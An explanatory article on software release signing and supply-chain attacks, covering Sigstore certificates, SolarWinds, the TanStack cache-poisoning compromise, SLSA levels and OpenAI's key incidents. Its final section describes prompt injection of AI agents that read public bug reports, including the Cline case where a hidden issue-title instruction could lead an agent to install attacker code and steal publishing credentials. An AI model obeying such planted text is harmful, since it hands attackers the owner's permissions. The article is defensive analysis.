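Many of these pipelines run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and sign through Sigstore. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains how a job gets a certificate from Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. For a job on GitHub, the whole process is roughly as follows:

1. GitHub issues the job an identity token, a short-lived credential that GitHub signs. It names the repository and workflow and has an expiry time.
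2. The job creates a new key pair and signs the name in the token with the new private key.
3. It sends Fulcio the token, the new public key and that signature.
4. Fulcio downloads GitHub's public keys and verifies the token. It then verifies the job's signature, which shows that the sender holds the new private key.
5. Fulcio prepares a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's name. It submits a preliminary version to a transparency log of certificates, adds the log's signed receipt and signs the final version.
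6. The job signs the release attestation with its private key and sends the signature to Rekor, a second transparency log, which records the time.

The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A user may install the package months later, so the user's computer doesn't check whether the certificate is valid now. If t is the time Rekor recorded, and the certificate was valid from a to b, the computer accepts the signature only if

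a ≤ t ≤ b.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a successful check shows only that the signer logged in to Sigstore under a certain identity at a certain time. It doesn't show that the signer should have been able to log in, or should have signed that file.

### What is a stolen token worth?

Suppose malware in a release job copies an identity token that expires in five minutes. The attacker creates a key pair on a laptop, signs the name in the token with the new private key, and sends the token, public key and signature to Fulcio. All the checks succeed. The signature proves that the attacker holds the private key, but not that the attacker obtained the token legitimately.

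A certificate issued just before the token expires works for another ten minutes, so the attacker can sign for

5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

Malware that stays in the job can extend this period by requesting fresh tokens until the job ends. The period is still far shorter than with a copied key for an ordinary code-signing certificate, which may now be valid for up to 460 days. Short-lived keys therefore limit how long an attack lasts, much as an HSM does once the owner has shut out the intruder, but they don't prevent the first false signature.

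Fulcio signs every certificate with a long-lived key, which its operator can keep in a cloud key service, in a file or, through PKCS#11, in an HSM. An HSM makes this key hard to copy, which helps prevent a thief from using a copy to issue certificates in anyone's name. But Fulcio has to sign automatically for every valid token, and Sigstore's *Security Model* states that Fulcio treats such a token as sufficient proof of identity. A thief with a workflow's valid token can therefore get a certificate signed by the HSM, just as the real workflow can. This is the same weakness that a networked HSM has in the publisher's signing service, but here it is in the authority that certifies the publisher's keys.

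How much an intruder can sign depends on what they control. An intruder who controls one account or workflow can sign whatever users trust that identity to sign. One who controls the identity provider can impersonate every account there, and one who controls Fulcio's server can impersonate anyone from any provider. Sigstore prepares for a compromise of Fulcio's server by keeping root keys offline, held by different people. With five root keys, for example, any three holders can withdraw trust in Fulcio's key from a stated time onwards, and earlier signatures still verify.

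Sigstore's other safeguard is its log of certificates, since users' software should reject any certificate missing from it. Sigstore offers a free program that monitors the log for entries under a given identity, which is most useful if the identity rarely signs anything. If a workflow publishes every day, a false entry under its name looks like the others, and only comparing the log with the approved releases would expose it.

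### SolarWinds, 2020

Attackers don't need to forge signing requests if they can change the software before the publisher signs it. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence got into the company's build system and installed a program that the security company CrowdStrike later named SUNSPOT.

When the compiler started building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door, then restored the original after the compiler finished. The back door was never in the source repository, so developers who reviewed the code there would not have found it.

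SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and distributed it from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The security company FireEye disclosed the back door in December, after investigating a break-in to its own network.

Keeping the key in an HSM would have made no difference, and neither would comparing signatures with approved releases, because SolarWinds itself requested the signature for a release it meant to publish. A release attestation from the same build system would have named the right repository and commit, and a careful customer who followed it would have found clean source code. An independent rebuild on another machine could have exposed the back door if Orion's builds had been reproducible.

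### TanStack, 11 May 2026

At SolarWinds the attackers controlled the build system. At TanStack, an open-source project that publishes libraries for building websites, someone with no account with the project took control of its releases. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the project's founder Tanner Linsley published the same day, reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute.

On 10 May the attacker made a public copy of the repository for TanStack's Router library, which anyone can do, and gave it an unrelated name to make it harder to find. The next morning they used the copy to submit a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. GitHub normally requires a maintainer's approval before it runs a newcomer's code, but one TanStack workflow, which measured the finished library's size, used a trigger that skips this approval. The workflow built the proposed code, and so ran the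 attacker's program, with access to the main repository's shared resources.

That program put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time. The workflow's author had tried to restrict the job to reading, but jobs save caches with a separate internal credential that the restriction doesn't cover. Jobs find a cache by its name, which TanStack's workflows computed as

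name = "Linux-pnpm-store-" ‖ H(lockfile),

where the lockfile lists the exact package versions the project uses. The lockfile is public, so the attacker could work out which name the release job would look for. The digest covers only the list and not the cached files, so the name stayed the same when their contents changed.

GitHub saved the poisoned cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later the attacker reduced the pull request to an empty change and closed it. The altered files then went unused for almost eight hours.

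At 19:15 a maintainer accepted a harmless correction from another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache and ran the attacker's programs. They searched the memory of the process that manages the job, extracted an identity token and used it to publish packages straight to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second correction, accepted a minute after the first, started another run that ended the same way. In InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the publishing phase lasts just six minutes. By its end npm had accepted two malicious versions of each package:

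42 × 2 = 84.

According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), when someone installed an infected package, the malware collected their cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. It also looked up which npm packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI developer Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

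The attacker did not steal an npm password or change the release workflow file. The malicious packages carried valid release attestations in which every field was accurate, including the names of TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch of its code.

TanStack had no key that an HSM could have protected. If it had signed with a conventional key in an HSM, the attacker's programs would have been running in a job that was allowed to request signatures. The intruders on Adobe's build server were in the same position.

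### How TanStack found out

Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions, since TanStack had no alarm on its own releases. According to the post-mortem's summary, a researcher at StepSecurity publicly detected them within 20 minutes, while its timeline lists a detailed report that another researcher opened at about 19:50. By either account, the malware was public knowledge within about half an hour of the first malicious release.

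TanStack attributes part of this speed to luck. The malware broke the project's tests, so both runs failed even though packages appeared on npm during them. The SLSA project, which maintains a standard for build security, points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught this within minutes. The alert would have taken little effort, but it would miss an attacker who leaves the tests working.

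The packages were hard to withdraw. Revoking the certificates would have been pointless, because they expired after ten minutes and the signatures remain valid when checked against the time in the log. The packages had to be removed from npm, which doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only deprecate most of the versions and ask npm's staff to delete them, and people could still install them for hours. Anyone who keeps private copies of npm packages needs a separate list of digests to reject.

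### What separates Level 2 from Level 3?

Several reports said TanStack's malicious packages carried valid attestations of "SLSA Build Level 3". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build platform protects its builds and the attestations it produces. The table below summarizes the levels in SLSA's *Build* track, and its last column shows what each level leaves open.

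| Build level | What the platform must do | What malicious code in a build may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a record of how it built the package | Forge the record easily |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted service that generates and signs the record | Influence other builds, or get at the signing credentials |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing secrets away from build steps | Change the output of its own build |

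The reports gave the wrong level. According to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. SLSA's *Bringing improved supply chain security to the Node.js ecosystem* (2023) had already put them at Level 2 when they were introduced, before the attack, and offered a separate build tool for projects that wanted Level 3. GitHub also gives Level 2 as the default for attestations from its own service.

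Level 2 protects users against an outsider who uploads an imitation of a package, because the outsider can't get an attestation that names the genuine repository without running something in that repository's pipeline. But Level 2 doesn't require the platform to keep one job's files out of another job, and the attacker got in through files that crossed between jobs.

SLSA's specification sets five isolation rules for Level 3. The platform must ensure that:

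- no build can reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs attestations;
- builds running at the same time cannot influence each other;
- no build can affect the environment of a later one, so each starts in a fresh environment;
- no build can put false entries into a cache that another build uses;
- the platform opens no service for remote control of a build unless it records those interactions in the attestation.

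The SLSA project counts three violations of its standard at TanStack. The pull request's job poisoned the cache, that job's files persisted into the release job, and the release job exposed its signing identity. If the platform had enforced the rule against cache poisoning, the release job would have restored clean files and the attacker's programs would never have started. The project is defending its own standard, but its argument is sound because the poisoned cache was the attacker's only way into the release job.

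Claiming Level 3 does not by itself give a project this protection. On GitHub, projects usually reach Level 3 by having a shared, reusable workflow run the build, so they no longer write their own signing steps. If that workflow restored the project's ordinary cache, the altered files would still get into the build. The project also has to trust the workflow's maintainers, since an attacker who changed the workflow could affect every project that uses it.

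Users also have to require the higher level. Suppose TanStack had built its packages at Level 3 but left a publishing credential where another compromised job could take it. The attacker could then have uploaded packages with a weaker attestation or none. A user's computer would have rejected them only if someone had configured it to require Level 3 from that project.

### What even Level 3 leaves open

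Level 3 shows that the platform ran the stated build without outside interference, but not that the source was free of malicious code. If an attacker persuades a maintainer to accept a change containing a back door, a Level 3 platform will compile it and issue an accurate attestation. The same happens if the back door is in a library that the project downloads.

The SLSA level covers only whether "a well-intentioned build runs securely". A project may still write an unsafe build, such as one that sends part of the work to a computer the platform doesn't protect. The standard also doesn't cover the trigger that let a stranger's code run at TanStack. Even if the cache had been safe, the attacker could have used that trigger for other purposes, such as stealing credentials.

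The build platform must itself generate or verify almost every field in the attestation, but the build's own steps may supply the names and digests of the finished files. The platform then signs a digest it did not compute, which resembles blind signing. This gives an attacker inside the build little extra power, because someone who controls the build steps can already change the files. But it makes the attestation weaker evidence of what the build produced than of where and how it ran.

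Level 3 also assumes that nobody has taken over the platform. Intruders who controlled the build system, as in the SolarWinds attack, could change both the build and the record of it. Using a fresh environment for each build would remove malware left over from an earlier job, but not malware that intruders had added to the template for those environments.

Version 1.2 of the standard has a separate Source Track, which records how a change entered the repository, including whether the project required review and who took part. A company could refuse any package whose source lacks that record, so an attacker would have to get past the reviewers as well as the build platform. The record would still be accurate if the reviewers approved a change without noticing a back door in it.

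Stricter attestation checks would not have helped TanStack's users, because a rule that accepted only the expected repository, workflow and branch would have passed all 84 versions. The *Security model* of PyPI, the main Python package registry, warns that attestations don't replace basic precautions such as limiting who can start a publishing workflow.

TanStack said the missing control was review of each release. Once the project had registered its release workflow with npm, any code running in that workflow could obtain a token and publish. TanStack is considering a return to short-lived conventional tokens with manual review, or a check that detects publishing from an unexpected step. The check would have caught this attacker, who bypassed the publishing step, but not one who altered the package earlier and let the normal step publish it. A person who examined each release before approving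 it could stop both kinds of attacker.

### OpenAI and the Axios library, March 2026

OpenAI had two incidents in which attackers put its ordinary long-lived signing keys at risk, both times through other people's software. In the first, on 31 March 2026, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex, and to the credentials for submitting programs to Apple for notarization.

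OpenAI concluded that the malware probably had not copied the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the malware and loaded the certificate. It still treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it, so everyone using its Mac apps had to update them. OpenAI found no sign of misuse, and a review of everything Apple had notarized with the old certificate found nothing unexpected.

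If the key had been created in an HSM and made unextractable, the malware could not have copied it, whatever the order of events. OpenAI could then have compared the HSM's log with its own releases and kept the certificate if they matched. Instead, the company had to judge from timing whether the key had been copied. It concluded that the key probably had not been, but that was not enough to justify keeping it.

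An HSM would not have stopped signing requests from the workflow, which existed to get Mac applications signed. Malware running inside the workflow could have submitted its own program while the signing login was available. The workflow also held the notarization credentials, so the attacker could then have sent the signed program to Apple, where the malware scan would have been the main remaining obstacle. For notarization to be a check independent of signing, a company has to keep the two sets of credentials in different places.

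OpenAI traced the cause to two settings in the workflow. The workflow referred to one of its components by a floating tag, a label that the component's maintainer can move to new code at any time, instead of by a commit hash, which always identifies the same code. It also lacked a minimum release age, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published too recently. A 24-hour minimum would have prevented any job from installing TanStack's malicious versions before researchers reported them. The delay also applies to urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

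### OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026

Six weeks after the Axios incident, the malware from TanStack's packages reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the intruders got into some of the internal source code repositories the two could access, and took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories included signing certificates for products on iOS, macOS, Windows and Android. OpenAI replaced the certificates and began re-signing all its applications, though it had found no malware signed in its name.

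After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum release age and stronger protection for its pipeline credentials. The two computers had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download.

OpenAI says the keys were "impacted" but doesn't say whether the intruders copied them. The private keys for Apple and Android applications were probably stored in files. The Windows keys are harder to explain, because since June 2023 publishers have had to keep the keys for new, publicly trusted certificates in hardware. Either the Windows certificate predated that rule, or the repositories held a login for a key in hardware, which the intruders could have misused but not copied.

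If all these keys had been in HSMs, an intruder in the repositories would have found no key to copy, but might still have found a password for the signing service. OpenAI can change a password without customers having to update anything. A service that accepts requests only from listed machines, or requires machine attestation, would also have rejected the password when it came from the intruder's own computer. The remaining danger is that an intruder sends a request from a listed machine, so employees' laptops should not be on the list.

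Damage from such an attack can also be discovered late. The same malware hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Outside investigators from Mandiant began searching its logs only on 1 June and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users. Such a finding is reliable only if the intruder couldn't edit the logs and the company kept them for at least three weeks.

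### AI agents that build and release software

Software companies increasingly let AI agents write code, answer bug reports and start releases. A signing service handles an agent's request like any other, and the release attestation may not show that an agent was involved. The fields in GitHub's 2023 example identify the workflow, the commit and the event that started the run, but not the person or agent whose instruction led to it.

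Agents differ from build machines in that text can redirect them. An agent that reads bug reports from the public may follow a sentence written to look like an instruction from its owner. This is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent already has permission to act.

In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that the repository for Cline, an AI coding assistant, ran an AI agent on every new bug report and let it execute commands. An instruction hidden in a report's title could make the agent install an attacker's code. That code could poison the cache of the job that published Cline's nightly versions and steal the job's publishing credentials. About a week later somebody used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a different AI agent on users' computers. The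 token was probably stolen by the route Khan described. The attack on TanStack three months later was nearly the same, except that it didn't start with an AI agent.

A low failure rate gives little protection when attackers can keep trying. Suppose a hidden instruction fools an agent only once in 500 attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who submits 500 bug reports succeeds at least once with probability

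1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The owner therefore has to limit what a fooled agent can do. An agent that answers bug reports doesn't need an identity token for publishing, and publishing jobs shouldn't restore a cache that the agent can write to. If the agent prepares releases, it can propose one, and a separate job can request the signature after a person approves it. This keeps the token away from the agent, but the proposed release may still contain a back door.

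A second agent is a poor substitute for the human approver if it reads the same text as the first, because one hidden instruction might fool both. Bybit's signers had the same problem with their shared web page. A second agent would be more useful if it saw only the source code changes and the result of an independent rebuild, but an attacker who can write source code can put instructions in the code's comments.

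Attackers can now also disguise their commits as the work of AI agents. The malicious commit in the TanStack attack carried the name "claude" and a matching GitHub address, as if Anthropic's AI model had written it. TanStack established that the identity was made up. Git, the program that records code changes, lets authors enter any name, and a maintainer who sees dozens of genuine commits from an agent each week may not check another one closely. A company that gives its agents separate credentials and has them sign their commits can at least tell its own agent from an impostor. It still can't tell from the signature whether the agent was following its owner's instructions or an attacker's.
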